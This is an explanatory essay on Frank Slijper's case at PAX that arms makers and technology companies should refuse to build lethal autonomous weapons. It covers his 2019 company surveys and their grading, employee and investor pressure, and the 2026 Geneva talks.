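# Frank Slijper on the responsibility of arms makers and technology companies for autonomous weapons

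## Who Frank Slijper is and why he holds companies responsible

Frank Slijper is a researcher at PAX, a Dutch peace organisation in Utrecht. He studies arms makers and technology companies whose products could go into weapons that choose and attack their own targets. He argues that these companies should publicly refuse to help build such weapons, and that governments must agree on a treaty against them. PAX co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks the same treaty. In October 2019, the coalition had 129 member organisations in 60 countries.

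Much of his writing on the subject comes from Reprogramming War, a PAX research project that examines states, technology companies, the arms industry, and universities in turn as possible developers of autonomous weapons. Slijper was one of four authors of the technology survey, *Don't be evil?* (August 2019). He alone wrote the arms-industry volume, *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019), which contains the fullest statement of his case. For it, he reviewed the products of fifty companies and asked each about its policy. In June 2026 he returned to the subject with two co-authors in *When algorithms go to war*, which PAX published with the campaign group Privacy International.

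### How a weapon becomes autonomous

PAX defines a lethal autonomous weapon, popularly called a killer robot, as a weapon system that can select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Engineers could build this function into a drone, a tank, a fighter jet or a ship. PAX wants to keep meaningful human control, which means that a person, not an algorithm, effectively decides on selecting and attacking a target. That seems to require more than a human in the loop, where a weapon cannot fire until a person authorises it. Someone who approves a target in two seconds, with no way to check it, has authorised the shot but decided very little. Slijper does not always distinguish between the two ideas, and in 2019 he accepted a clear policy of keeping a human in the loop as sufficient for his best grade.

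His main example is the Kargu, a small drone made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. It is a loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile that circles over an area until it finds a target to strike. The Kargu weighs under 7 kilograms, flies for 30 minutes and has a range of 15 kilometres. An operator can enter a target's coordinates and let the drone carry out the attack, which STM advertises as the ability to "autonomously fire-and-forget". A person still chooses the location in that case. STM then worked on adding AI, including facial recognition, which could let an operator enter a description instead of a location and have software select whoever matched it. STM's general manager spoke of flying up to thirty Kargus as a swarm, which would leave a single operator less attention for each drone.

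Slijper calls this sequence a slippery slope because no single addition looks like the moment when a person hands over the decision to kill. Weapons lie on a continuum from simple automation to full autonomy, and the human role shrinks one function at a time. An earlier PAX report, *Where to draw the line*, quoted in a paper from Old Dominion University, makes the same point in nearly the same words. "We are dangerously close to crossing the line to lethal autonomous weapons," Slijper said in PAX's press release launching *Slippery Slope*.

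Some products already let the operator choose how autonomous they are. A manager at the American company Lockheed Martin described "dialable autonomy", in which the operator turns an aircraft's independence up or down. Slijper also cites researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who found that an Israeli loitering munition, the Orbiter 1K, can find, track and attack targets by itself or with a human in the loop.

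The Kargu's level of autonomy in 2019 is less certain than the publicity suggested. PAX said without qualification in its press release that the Kargu can select targets by facial recognition. *The Slippery Slope to Autonomous Killing Machines*, an opinion article for Inter Press Service by Slijper's colleague Maaike Beenes (2019), made the same claim, and its title makes it easy to mistake for his work. In the report, Slijper wrote only that STM was working on the feature. He declined to draw conclusions about how autonomous any product was, because companies do not publish enough technical detail. He also distrusted the brochures, because manufacturers had long used "autonomous" as a selling point, sometimes for machines that were merely automated, and many began to advertise "human control" once the public debate started.

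Slijper gives military reasons why one step on the slope leads to the next: commanders want to react faster than the enemy, keep soldiers out of danger, and keep operating where remote control fails. He adds that it is a small step from software that identifies a target unaided to software that destroys it, and that this step could be taken with existing technology.

Some weapons, however, have stopped short of full autonomy. Slijper told the Finnish newspaper Kansan Uutiset that most automated weapons to date are static and react to an incoming threat such as a missile or an aircraft, and he concedes in *Slippery Slope* that some of the systems he lists have served for years without major legal or ethical trouble. Outside rules can also limit a weapon's autonomy. The Australian company DefendTex sells a grenade-sized drone that does most of its own flying, identifying and tracking, but its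 chief executive said the drone would never attack without human confirmation because the Australian defence ministry has strict rules on autonomy. Weapons seem most likely to move toward full autonomy where no customer or law sets a limit, which is close to what Slijper concludes.

### The case against the companies

Slijper objects to autonomous weapons mainly because he believes nobody should delegate a decision over life and death to a machine. He also has legal doubts about whether such a weapon could tell civilians from combatants or judge if the expected harm to civilians is proportionate to the military gain, and about who would answer for an unlawful killing. He sees a threat to peace as well, since states might go to war more readily if they risked no soldiers and could hide their part in an attack. Algorithms on opposing sides might escalate a fight faster than people could follow.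 And because the weapons need no rare materials, they could become cheap enough for warlords and terrorists to buy.

Only some of these objections depend on the limits of current software. Beenes wrote that judging context is exactly what "algorithms are really bad at", an objection that weakens as software improves. The moral objection would still apply to a perfectly accurate machine, as would the worry about speed and spread, which better technology could well make worse.

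The second step is that companies make these weapons possible. States rely on arms producers to develop them, and most progress in AI has come from technology firms working mainly on civilian products. In Quartz's *With no laws to stop them, defense firms are on track*, an article on his 2019 report, Slijper said that firms develop such weapons because they believe militaries want them. Cindy Otis, a former CIA military analyst, had made a similar point to Quartz for an earlier article. She said of firms that where governments show interest and "there's no regulation on them, they'll do it".

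The third step in Slijper's argument is that no treaty forbids companies from contributing to autonomous weapons. He concludes that if a company can foresee where its technology may end up, and no law restrains it, it has to set its own limit and publish it. When PAX published its report on states and military AI in the spring of 2019, he called on companies to "clarify that they will not contribute in any way" to lethal autonomous weapons, according to EWDN's *AI arms race is starting, states and private companies should stop it*.

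Slijper says that armed forces' use of AI is not necessarily a problem, and gives autonomous take-off and landing, navigation and refuelling as examples. He welcomes robots that clear sea mines, tens of thousands of which still lie around Europe from the two world wars. A company can therefore meet his demand and still sell to armies, as long as it does not work on systems that select and attack targets without meaningful human control.

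### What states owe and what companies owe

Slijper puts the primary duty on states. In *Slippery Slope* he asks them to lead the way to a pre-emptive ban, and asks companies to act "in the meantime". He told Quartz that until states agree on rules or a ban, "the fear is very real that companies will be crossing this plane" and fielding weapons without sufficient human control. *When algorithms go to war*, published seven years later, also puts international rules first, holding that company policies are no substitute for them.

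Slijper predicts that without a ban, an arms race will push less responsible companies to build autonomous weapons. If so, when one firm refuses a contract, a competitor may take it and build the weapon anyway. His partial answer is that each public refusal strengthens the norm that people must keep control, which makes a treaty easier to reach. This is plausible but slow, and it depends on many firms speaking up. Another possible answer is that a company should not take part in a grave wrong even when its refusal changes nothing. Slijper's language about responsibility suggests this view, though he does not spell out the argument.

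### From "could be used in" to "is responsible for"

The word "could" is the weakest part of Slijper's argument. He says he is concerned about products that could be used in lethal autonomous weapons, and he holds companies responsible for being mindful of such uses. For STM, such a use is easy to infer because the Kargu is a weapon, its buyer is an army, and STM itself is adding the software that recognises targets.

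It is much longer for makers of dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses, such as image recognition or cloud computing. Software that finds a face in a photo album can also find one in a drone's camera feed. DefendTex builds its drone largely from commercially available technology to bring the price down to about 500 dollars, and the suppliers may never learn where their parts went. Taken literally, "could be used in" covers almost every camera and processor on the market.

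*Slippery Slope* itself uses the word broadly. Slijper lists the MQ-25 Stingray, an unmanned tanker aircraft, among Boeing's relevant systems, although refuelling is one of the uses he calls unproblematic. He includes it because it grew out of an abandoned programme for a strike drone, carries surveillance equipment, and "could still evolve into a weaponised version". That may be a good reason to watch the aircraft, but it is a weak reason to hold Boeing responsible for an autonomous weapon.

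The step is easier to defend if the duty is modest. Slijper observes that a dual-use technology may have a harmless purpose while outsiders cannot tell how the company prevents its conversion, and he asks the company to explain this, not to stop making the product. Clingendael Spectator's *Don’t Be Evil* similarly reports PAX's position that technology firms must make explicit where they draw the line. Almost any firm can state a policy and put a condition in a contract. But a firm should be blamed for what a customer later builds only if it had at least some knowledge of the customer's purpose and some power to refuse or to attach terms. Slijper's general formula does not distinguish a cloud provider with a defence ministry as a named client, which has both, from a camera maker selling through wholesalers, which has neither.

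### The premises in 2026

In 2019, no military was known to have attacked with the kind of weapons Slijper was arguing about. Later reports suggest that some have, so a ban could hardly be called pre-emptive now. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2 against retreating fighters the year before. The panel described the weapon as programmed to attack without a data link to its operator, but did not say that one had killed anybody on its own. In October 2023 the journalist David Hambling reported in *New Scientist* that Ukrainian drones from the company Saker were finding and attacking Russian targets without human assistance, and so may have been killing people that way. Outsiders can rarely verify such accounts, because wreckage does not show whether a person or a program chose the target.

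The premise that no treaty forbids these weapons still holds. States have discussed them in Geneva since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Its review conference opened on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026) describes the week in detail in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In 2019 Slijper had counted 29 states in favour of a ban, which is a stricter demand.

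The majority then gradually gave way to win over Russia and the United States. By half past three on Saturday morning, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its legal force. Løvold plainly favours a treaty and relies partly on talk in the corridors, but Ziegler (2026) reports the same result in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, a law professor's summary for students in Lausanne. The 128 member states could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding law. Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. The period that Slijper calls "in the meantime" therefore has no set end for companies.

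Even a successful conference might have led to few demands on companies. In September an expert group under the CCW had adopted a report with elements for future rules. In *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, Willemsen (2026) presents an analysis of that text by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), which found that it places few direct obligations on companies developing autonomous capabilities. This is normal for arms treaties, which bind states and leave them to bind their industries through national law. HCSS recommends stronger technical standards, a structured role for industry and independent experts in drafting the rules, and continuous legal review of systems that a manufacturer or an army modifies. Continuous review is directly relevant to Slijper's slope, because a drone that passed its legal review as a remotely piloted weapon can gain the ability to choose targets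 through a later software update.

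## What he asks of companies and how the 2019 surveys graded them

No treaty binds companies, so Slijper has to ask them to limit themselves. In 2019 he asked them to commit publicly to not contributing to lethal autonomous weapons, to adopt a clear policy to that effect, and to make sure their employees know what they are working on and can discuss their concerns openly. He and three co-authors made these demands of technology firms in *Don't be evil?*, and three months later he made them of arms makers in *Slippery Slope*.

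As an example of a public commitment, he cites a July 2018 pledge not to develop lethal autonomous weapons, signed by companies and individual researchers. It was published by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Signing takes a few minutes, so the policy is the more substantial part of what he asks for.

### How the policy would work

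Slijper wants an arms maker's policy to include three measures. An ethics committee would assess each new project. Engineers would build meaningful human control into the weapon's design and development. The company would add a clause to its contracts, especially those with defence ministries and other arms producers, barring the use of its technology in lethal autonomous weapons.

Suppose an army asks the maker of a remotely driven gun robot to add software that recognises people. The committee would have to find out what the army would use it for. If the project went ahead, the engineers could design the robot so that the software cannot pass a target to the gun until an operator has examined the target and decided to fire. The contract clause would apply after delivery, when the army might connect its own software.

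PAX's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and the tech sector* makes the same recommendations to technology firms, except that it replaces human control in design with an assessment of all the technology a firm develops and its possible uses. The change makes sense because a company that sells image recognition does not design the weapon and so cannot build human control into it. The company can only try to foresee such uses and forbid them by contract.

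A contract clause works only if the seller can discover a breach and is willing to act against the customer, which is often a government. Slijper's recommendations do not cover monitoring after a sale, who should sit on the ethics committee, or whether the committee could stop a project. A company could therefore adopt all three measures with a committee that approves everything.

### What the 2026 demands add

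By June 2026 Slijper was asking for considerably more. In *When algorithms go to war*, he and his co-authors call on companies to stop making and selling lethal autonomous weapons, to stop supplying AI for the use of force until international rules exist, and to carry out human rights due diligence. Due diligence here means finding, preventing and reducing harm that a company's products or customers cause to people.

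The demand about AI for the use of force goes furthest. Read literally, it seems to cover decision-support systems, which suggest targets or actions to military staff but do not fire. In 2019 a company could sell such software and still satisfy Slijper, as long as a person effectively decided on each attack. Under the new demand, the company would have to withhold the software even then. It would also have no say over how long to wait, and after the weak outcome in Geneva the wait could be long. A cloud provider with a few defence contracts could probably comply, but an arms maker would find it much harder because most of its products are for the use of force.

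Due diligence fills part of the gap in the earlier policy. An ethics committee reviews a project before the company commits to it, but due diligence has to continue after the sale, when customers use the product and the harm occurs.

### Fifty technology firms

PAX used the 2019 demands as a yardstick in two surveys of fifty companies each. For the first, it chose technology firms from 12 countries in six fields: big tech, hardware, AI software and system integration, pattern recognition, autonomous and swarming drones, and ground robots. It asked them about their current activities and their policies on lethal autonomous weapons. PAX's *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots*, which announced the results and named Slijper as lead author, lists three criteria:

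- whether the company develops technology that could be relevant to lethal autonomous weapons
- whether it works on relevant military projects
- whether it has committed to not contributing to such weapons

PAX graded companies with a clear commitment as best practice, and those with relevant technology and military projects but no commitment as high concern. Gronlund explains in *New Report* (2019), a summary for the Future of Life Institute, that some medium-concern firms did military work but answered that they were not working on autonomous weapons, while others had no known military work and did not answer. PAX placed seven companies at best practice, 22 at medium concern and 21 at high concern.

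A company's answer to PAX could affect its grade. IBM and Oracle both bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract, and both failed to qualify. IBM, which had also built supercomputers for nuclear weapons research, told PAX that it was not developing lethal autonomous weapons and was rated medium concern. Oracle was rated high concern, which, according to Gronlund, was the grade for companies that did military work and did not respond. Amazon and Microsoft, then still competing for JEDI, were also rated high concern. In PAX's announcement, Slijper asked why companies like Microsoft and Amazon were not denying that they were developing these weapons.

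The seven companies rated best practice were Animal Dynamics, Arbe Robotics, General Robotics, Google, Hivemapper, SoftBank and VisionLabs. Their assurances varied widely in strength. VisionLabs, a Russian facial recognition company, said its contracts prohibit military use and that it monitors what its partners develop. Arbe Robotics, an Israeli company that had moved from military work to cars, said it would sign agreements in which customers confirm they make no military use of its technology. SoftBank, the Japanese owner of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, said it had no weapons business and did not intend to develop technology for military purposes.

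Two of the seven companies were closer to the military. The British company Animal Dynamics had developed its Skeeter drone with money from a government defence laboratory, and its software lets the drone fly in a swarm. Its chief executive said that the company's charter rules out weaponising its products. General Robotics, an Israeli company, makes a remotely controlled armed robot called the Dogo for counter-terrorist units. The company held that a human must make the final decision. Hivemapper, whose software turns video into detailed maps, gave the weakest assurance that Gronlund quotes. Its chief executive wanted "a world where humans are in control and responsible for all lethal decisions", which expresses a hope but does not commit the company to refusing any sale.

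Google came closest to having the ethics review that PAX recommends. It told PAX that it had set up a formal review structure and assessed more than 100 projects, products and deals. Its 2018 AI Principles ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people. *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons* (Klare, 2019), an article for the Arms Control Association, connects this promise to staff protests against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to interpret drone video. The wording left room for surveillance systems, because injuring people is not their principal purpose, even if an army later picks its targets from what they find.

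The companies graded high concern varied widely in how closely their work related to weapons. The Canadian company AerialX made a drone that can identify, track and ram another drone by itself, and was adapting it to carry a warhead. Amazon had the same grade, and its listed projects were a cloud contract and facial recognition. Some grades fit the criteria poorly. SenseTime and Yitu, two Chinese facial recognition companies, were graded high concern, but Gronlund's table lists police projects and no military ones for them. The American company Neurala sold software that identifies targets for military drones, and Gronlund quotes no denial from it. Without a denial, it should have been graded high concern, but PAX graded it medium.

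### Fifty arms makers

For the second survey, Slijper started with twelve companies that both the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the trade publication *Defense News* rank among the world's twenty largest arms producers. He added lower-ranked companies that had become active in unmanned and increasingly autonomous systems, and about a dozen smaller firms with relevant niche products. Because he chose many of the companies for their work on such systems, the results do not show how common that work is across the industry.

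He asked fifty companies whether they were researching, developing or producing lethal autonomous weapons or key components of them. They could answer yes, no, or that they preferred not to say. He also asked whether they had a position or policy to ensure that their work did not contribute to such weapons, and if not, why not. Eleven companies responded, and eight of them answered the questions.

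The criteria were nearly the same as for technology firms, except that the second was now whether the company worked on increasingly autonomous weapons. To be rated best practice, a company had to respond with a clear position or policy for keeping a human in the loop. A company was of high concern if it worked on such weapons, appeared to have no policy and gave no meaningful response. Medium concern again covered both companies that worked on relevant technology and explained how they ensured human control, and companies that had no known work of that kind and did not respond. Slijper placed four companies at best practice, 16 at medium concern and 30 at high concern.

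The key to his table does not clearly distinguish the top two grades, because it describes both as being for companies that explain how they ensure human control. Which of the two a company received seems to have depended on how clear its policy was, as three of the companies illustrate.

QinetiQ, a British company, met the first two criteria for concern because it worked on the Titan, a ground robot that can carry weapons, and on the Taranis combat drone. But it answered that its ethics committee had drafted, and its main board had approved, a group-wide policy against developing any system that can fire a weapon without human intervention. It added that only trained military personnel can decide on target acquisition and firing with the armed Titan. Slijper graded the company best practice.

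Northrop Grumman, the only American company to respond, had built the X-47B, an unmanned aircraft the size of a strike fighter that can take off from an aircraft carrier and land on it autonomously. The company denied developing weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, but conceded that it had no specific policy on the subject and referred Slijper to its general human rights policy. Its response fell short of best practice but was enough to avoid a rating of high concern, so it belongs in the medium category.

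Lockheed Martin makes the LRASM, a long-range anti-ship missile that can use targeting data to locate and destroy a ship where communications fail. The company marketed it as "autonomous" until 2014. Slijper graded Lockheed as high concern because he found no clear policy and received no answer from the company. He also cites a *New York Times* report in which the Pentagon called the missile only semi-autonomous, while Lockheed and the Pentagon's research agency declined to explain how it chooses targets because the information was classified. The grade reflects the company's failure to assure outsiders that the missile is under human control, not a finding that it isn't. Northrop Grumman avoided the same grade with a reply of a few sentences.

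### What the arms makers answered

Besides QinetiQ, the companies graded as best practice were Milrem of Estonia, Leonardo of Italy and Arquus, a French subsidiary of Volvo that makes armoured vehicles. Arquus answered most plainly that a weapon must be under meaningful human control at all times and may never open fire autonomously. It said it understood this to be French army policy too, so the commitment may partly reflect what its main customer wants.

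Milrem makes the THeMIS, a tracked robot on which other companies mount their weapons. It told Slijper that its work on autonomy concerned only movement, such as driving between waypoints and avoiding obstacles, and that the vehicle could not target anything by itself. It also said it chooses partners who share its values.

Leonardo's grade looks generous. The company denied working on lethal autonomous weapons and said that autonomous systems in safety-critical settings must be subject to supervision and human control. But it cited two standards, human in the loop and human *on* the loop. Under the second, the system can act without waiting for permission while a person supervises and may step in. A company could follow that standard and sell a weapon that fires unless somebody stops it in time, which falls short of the human in the loop that Slijper required for best practice.

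He found the answers of four other companies, including Northrop Grumman, ST Engineering and Thales, less clear, although all four said they were not developing such weapons. ST Engineering, of Singapore, promised to comply with Singapore's laws, United Nations sanctions and the treaties Singapore has signed. Since there was no treaty on autonomous weapons, the last promise added nothing on this subject. Thales, a French company, had been much blunter in public. Its chief executive, Patrice Caine, told journalists in January 2019, "It's not that difficult to say no to killer robots." But Thales answered the survey with a general description of its AI programme, in which humans "always remain in control", and mentioned an ethics charter still in preparation.

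The British company BAE Systems gave the most revealing answer, because Slijper could compare it with an earlier one. In 2018 BAE told the German organisation Facing Finance that it believed there should always be a human in the loop for key decisions, including the use of lethal force. A year later it told Slijper that it supported its customers' view that there needs to be "human input over the use of force". Slijper points out that "input" suggests a more distant and limited role than "control". A person who enters a search area and a type of target has given input, even if software then finds and attacks the target. BAE had also begun to attribute the principle to its customers, whose views can change. The new wording doesn't prove that BAE had changed its weapons, and its chairman had called autonomous weapons "fundamentally wrong".

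Two Israeli makers of loitering munitions, both graded as being of high concern, declined to take part. Elbit wrote that it could not go beyond its published information, and IAI wrote that it would not participate "at this point".

The strongest statement from industry came from outside the survey. In early 2019 the BDI, the federation of German industry, published a position paper on AI. In it, the BDI argued that a machine must not make the final decision to use a weapon against humans, and called on the German government to advocate a binding ban on such systems. Slijper calls this rather unique for such a broad body. The BDI also went further than most of the companies, which described their own conduct, by asking for a law that would apply to their competitors as well.

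### What the grades measure

Neither survey included an audit. If a company sent a clear policy, PAX gave it credit without checking whether engineers followed the policy, and Slijper did not judge how autonomous the products actually were. The grades therefore measure public commitment, and a company's conduct could be better or worse than its grade.

The Titan robot is a modified THeMIS, so two companies rated "best practice", Milrem and QinetiQ, had a part in it. In September 2019, a team from Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, both rated "high concern", test-fired anti-tank missiles from it. Its operating system accepts new software that increases its autonomy. Milrem and QinetiQ may be entirely sincere in their assurances, but what the robot can ultimately do also depends on other companies and on the army that buys it.

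The first question was also easy to answer with a denial, because it used PAX's definition of the weapons and left each company to judge what control is meaningful. A company that considers two seconds of approval meaningful could have answered no in good faith. Northrop Grumman's denial repeats PAX's definition almost word for word.

A company's silence is even harder to interpret. Slijper's emails to CASC, a large Chinese arms producer, bounced, and its website had no contact form. CASC was still rated as high concern, though it may never have seen the questions. Because it makes loitering munitions and had no clear public policy that Slijper could find, the grade is defensible as a warning to outsiders, but not as criticism of CASC for refusing to answer.

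Other companies that did not answer the questions received a better grade, medium concern. Only eight arms makers answered, and four of those were graded best practice, so at least 12 of the 16 companies at medium concern did not answer. Under the rule, these should be companies not known to work on relevant autonomous weapons technology. Yet the table gives examples of autonomous systems for 49 of the 50 companies. Slijper must have judged some of these systems less relevant than others, but he does not explain how he decided this.

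For the same reason, the totals do not show that arms makers were less willing than technology firms to make a commitment. Among the companies that did not reply, a phone company with no military contracts was rated medium concern, while a maker of loitering munitions was rated high. The low response rate is better evidence of reluctance, though bounced emails explain some of the missing replies.

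The surveys did put companies' positions on record, so later answers can be checked against them. Slijper could notice BAE's retreat from "in the loop" to "input" only because Facing Finance had asked the company a year before.

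## Pressure from employees, customers and investors

A poor grade from PAX harms a company only if people the company depends on take notice. Engineers can refuse a task, protest or leave, and those who understand machine learning are hard to replace. Customers can damage a brand. Investors can attach conditions to their money or take it elsewhere.

### How Google's staff ended a contract

In 2017 Google began supplying Project Maven with image-recognition software that picked out objects in drone footage, so that military analysts had less of it to watch. Google described this use as non-offensive because people reviewed whatever the software flagged. Most of its staff learned of the work only in early 2018, and in April thousands signed an open letter calling on the company to withdraw, as Klare recounts. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked for a published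 and enforced policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

About 4,000 of some 85,000 employees eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned. According to Bloomberg, nine engineers refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates sensitive data from other networks. Google needed the feature to compete for more secret military work, but postponed it after they refused. Managers also worried about the press. The New York Times published an email in which Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, warned colleagues that weaponised AI was "red meat to the media".

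On 1 June 2018 the head of Google Cloud, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it expired the following year. Google published its AI Principles within a week. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said then that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The staff had asked for an end to all work on warfare technology, but Google made a narrower promise about weapons. In October Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, the Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles.

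In Quartz, Slijper's colleague Daan Kayser linked Google's guidelines to the employee opposition to Maven that preceded them, and the timing supports him. But the contract was also cheap to give up, reportedly worth about 9 million dollars at first, though managers hoped it would lead to much more. The Pentagon kept Maven going with other suppliers, and in 2024 the US Army gave Palantir, an American data-analysis company, a contract worth up to 480 million dollars for the Maven Smart System, the programme's successor software. Google's staff changed what the company did for a time, until it dropped its promise about weapons in 2025, but they did not keep the technology from the army.

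### Clarifai and Microsoft

Staff can object only to work they know about. Clarifai, a New York start-up that makes image-recognition software, also worked on Maven, and some of its employees did not fully know what they were building. Slijper's demand that companies inform their employees is meant to prevent this.

But information alone did not give them much influence. In January 2019 Liz O'Sullivan, a Clarifai employee, wrote to ask the chief executive, Matt Zeiler, to sign a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Her proposal was close to Slijper's first demand, a public commitment by the company. By her account, published by the American Civil Liberties Union, Zeiler called a company-wide meeting and said he was willing to sell autonomous weapons technology to the US government, and she resigned. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had left Google over Maven, put more emphasis on law. She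 told the Guardian in September 2019 that a treaty like the one on chemical weapons should outlaw killer robots that no human controls remotely.

Microsoft's employees knew what they were objecting to, but they also failed to stop it. In October 2018 a group of them published an anonymous letter urging the company not to bid for JEDI. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, answered that it would keep selling to the US military and that employees who objected could ask to work on something else. The offer was considerate to individuals but weakened their collective leverage, because an engineer who moves to another team no longer holds up the project.

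In February 2019, Microsoft employees wrote a second letter, asking the company to cancel a 479-million-dollar contract to adapt HoloLens, its augmented-reality headset, for soldiers and to set up an external ethics board. "We did not sign up to develop weapons," they wrote. Chief executive Satya Nadella replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect them. Microsoft won the JEDI contract that autumn, but the Pentagon later cancelled it. In 2021 the army ordered headsets under a contract worth up to 22 billion dollars.

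Neither contract was for a lethal autonomous weapon. A soldier wearing the headset still decides whether to fire, so Slijper's 2019 demands would have allowed the work. Many of the protesting employees wanted their company out of the war business altogether. A peace campaigner may welcome their help, but an employer can't satisfy them with the limited promise Slijper asked for.

### What customers can do

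Slijper used publicity deliberately. His public question to Microsoft and Amazon reached people well beyond PAX's readers when the South China Morning Post carried it in a news-agency report that listed Amazon, Microsoft and Intel among companies "putting the world at risk". He could also expect public support, since 61 per cent of respondents in a 26-country Ipsos poll he cites opposed lethal autonomous weapons.

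But customers who disapprove of a company's military work may not stop buying from it. Few people choose a search engine or an online shop based on the seller's defence contracts, and a business that runs on a company's cloud would need months to move. Google's managers seem to have feared bad press mainly because it hurt the company's image and employee morale. There is little evidence that consumer pressure is a separate force.

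Arms makers face even less of this pressure. Quartz, reporting on Slijper's survey, noted that companies like Lockheed Martin and Raytheon do almost all their business with militaries and so risk little from angry consumers. Slijper argues that arms makers build what they believe armed forces want. If so, defence ministries are the customers who could most easily stop them from building autonomous weapons. This fits the cases of DefendTex, whose chief executive cited Australia's strict rules on autonomy, and Arquus, which cited French army policy.

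Campaigners have since put more pressure on software suppliers. In June 2026 Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) called on technology companies and states to stop providing AI for the "military kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Like Slijper's demands that month, this would cover decision-support systems as well as weapons.

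### Employee action since 2024

Employers have become much less tolerant of protest than Google was in 2018. In April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government that Google shares with Amazon. The police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees within days, and the total soon reached about 50 by the organisers' count. The next month, some 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, signed a letter asking it to end its ties with military organisations. Time magazine reported in August that they had received no meaningful response.

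Microsoft dismissed two employees in October 2024 after they organised a vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza, and others in 2025 after disruptions at company events and a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith. In September 2025 it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, only after the Guardian reported that the unit used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The protests had kept employees' attention on the issue, but it is hard to say how much they influenced the decision beyond the newspaper's findings.

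In February 2026 several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, a rival AI company that had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. They asked their own leaders to refuse the same uses. Their demand is much closer to what Slijper wants than the protests over Nimbus, because they opposed weapons without human control without ruling out other military work. OpenAI still reached an agreement with the Pentagon within days, but said the agreement contained similar limits. In *When algorithms go to war*, a summary of the June 2026 report, PAX expects Pentagon contracts for generative AI at OpenAI and Google's parent company Alphabet to grow significantly.

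The money at stake helps explain the change. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle a joint cloud contract worth up to 9 billion dollars, about a thousand times the reported initial value of Google's part in Maven. Most engineers also lost bargaining power when the large technology companies began mass lay-offs in late 2022. Leading AI researchers kept theirs because companies still compete fiercely for them. A letter from a few dozen of them would probably worry a laboratory more than a petition signed by thousands of other people.

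PAX's 2026 demands are addressed to states, companies, investors and financial institutions. They do not repeat the 2019 demand that companies keep employees informed and let them discuss their concerns. That seems a loss, because among employees, customers and investors, only employees are known to have made a large company give up a military AI contract. The demand was also easy for companies to meet and useful to outsiders, who learned of Maven because people inside Google talked about it.

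### What PAX asks of investors

The demands now focus more on investors. PAX and Privacy International ask them to adopt investment and financing policies on military AI that address the risks to human rights. They also ask investors to require each company they finance to guarantee that its activities do not contribute to autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, or to AI systems for the use of force.

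Slijper addressed the main recommendations of his arms-industry survey to states and arms producers, not to investors. In December 2019, a month after the survey came out, his organisation, PAX (2019), asked the ethics council of Norway's state oil fund to add lethal autonomous weapons to the list of products the fund will not invest in. It also asked for meaningful human control to become a principle for judging other weapons. PAX argued that institutional investors influence how managers behave, and that this fund's rules had shaped those of other investors.

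A bank can put pressure on a company by refusing it a loan, which directly denies it money. Shareholders can question managers and vote at the annual meeting. Selling shares has a weaker effect, because the shares pass to another owner and the company loses no money. But if many large funds sell, the company may find it more expensive to raise new money, and the published reasons for the sales harm its reputation.

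Norway's fund set an encouraging precedent in 2002, when it excluded ST Engineering, the Singaporean company in Slijper's survey, for making anti-personnel landmines. In 2015 the company announced that it no longer made landmines or cluster munitions, and the fund later readmitted it. The norm against these weapons thus influenced a company whose government had joined neither of the treaties that ban them. But the change took thirteen years, and investors had a treaty that specified exactly which product to exclude.

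The guarantee that PAX wants would be much harder to give. PAX reports that chips from the American company Nvidia turn up in both Russian drones and American fighter jets. Nvidia could promise not to design a weapon or knowingly sell to the maker of one, but it could not honestly guarantee that its products make no contribution. An investor who insisted on the literal wording would have to sell its shares in Nvidia and most of the large cloud companies, and few pension funds could do that without making their holdings very different from the overall market. A guarantee limited to known customers and military contracts would be more realistic.

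### What investors have done

PAX's *NIBC first bank worldwide to adopt policy against killer robots* describes a Dutch bank's decision to exclude companies that produce lethal autonomous weapons. The exclusion is preventive, so NIBC can act before there is a treaty or a first proven use. "We don't want to invest in them," said Robin Willing of the bank. Hardly any company admits to making such weapons, so the policy's effect depends on which companies the bank is willing to count as producers.

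In 2020 a committee reviewing the ethical rules of Norway's oil fund took up PAX's idea and suggested excluding companies involved in lethal autonomous weapons, which it called "problematic as a matter of principle". PAX welcomed the suggestion as groundbreaking. The guidelines the government then adopted list nuclear weapons, cluster munitions and several others, but not autonomous weapons. In November 2025 the Norwegian parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while a commission reviewed the rules. The government had warned that the existing rules might force the fund to sell its holdings in the largest American technology companies.

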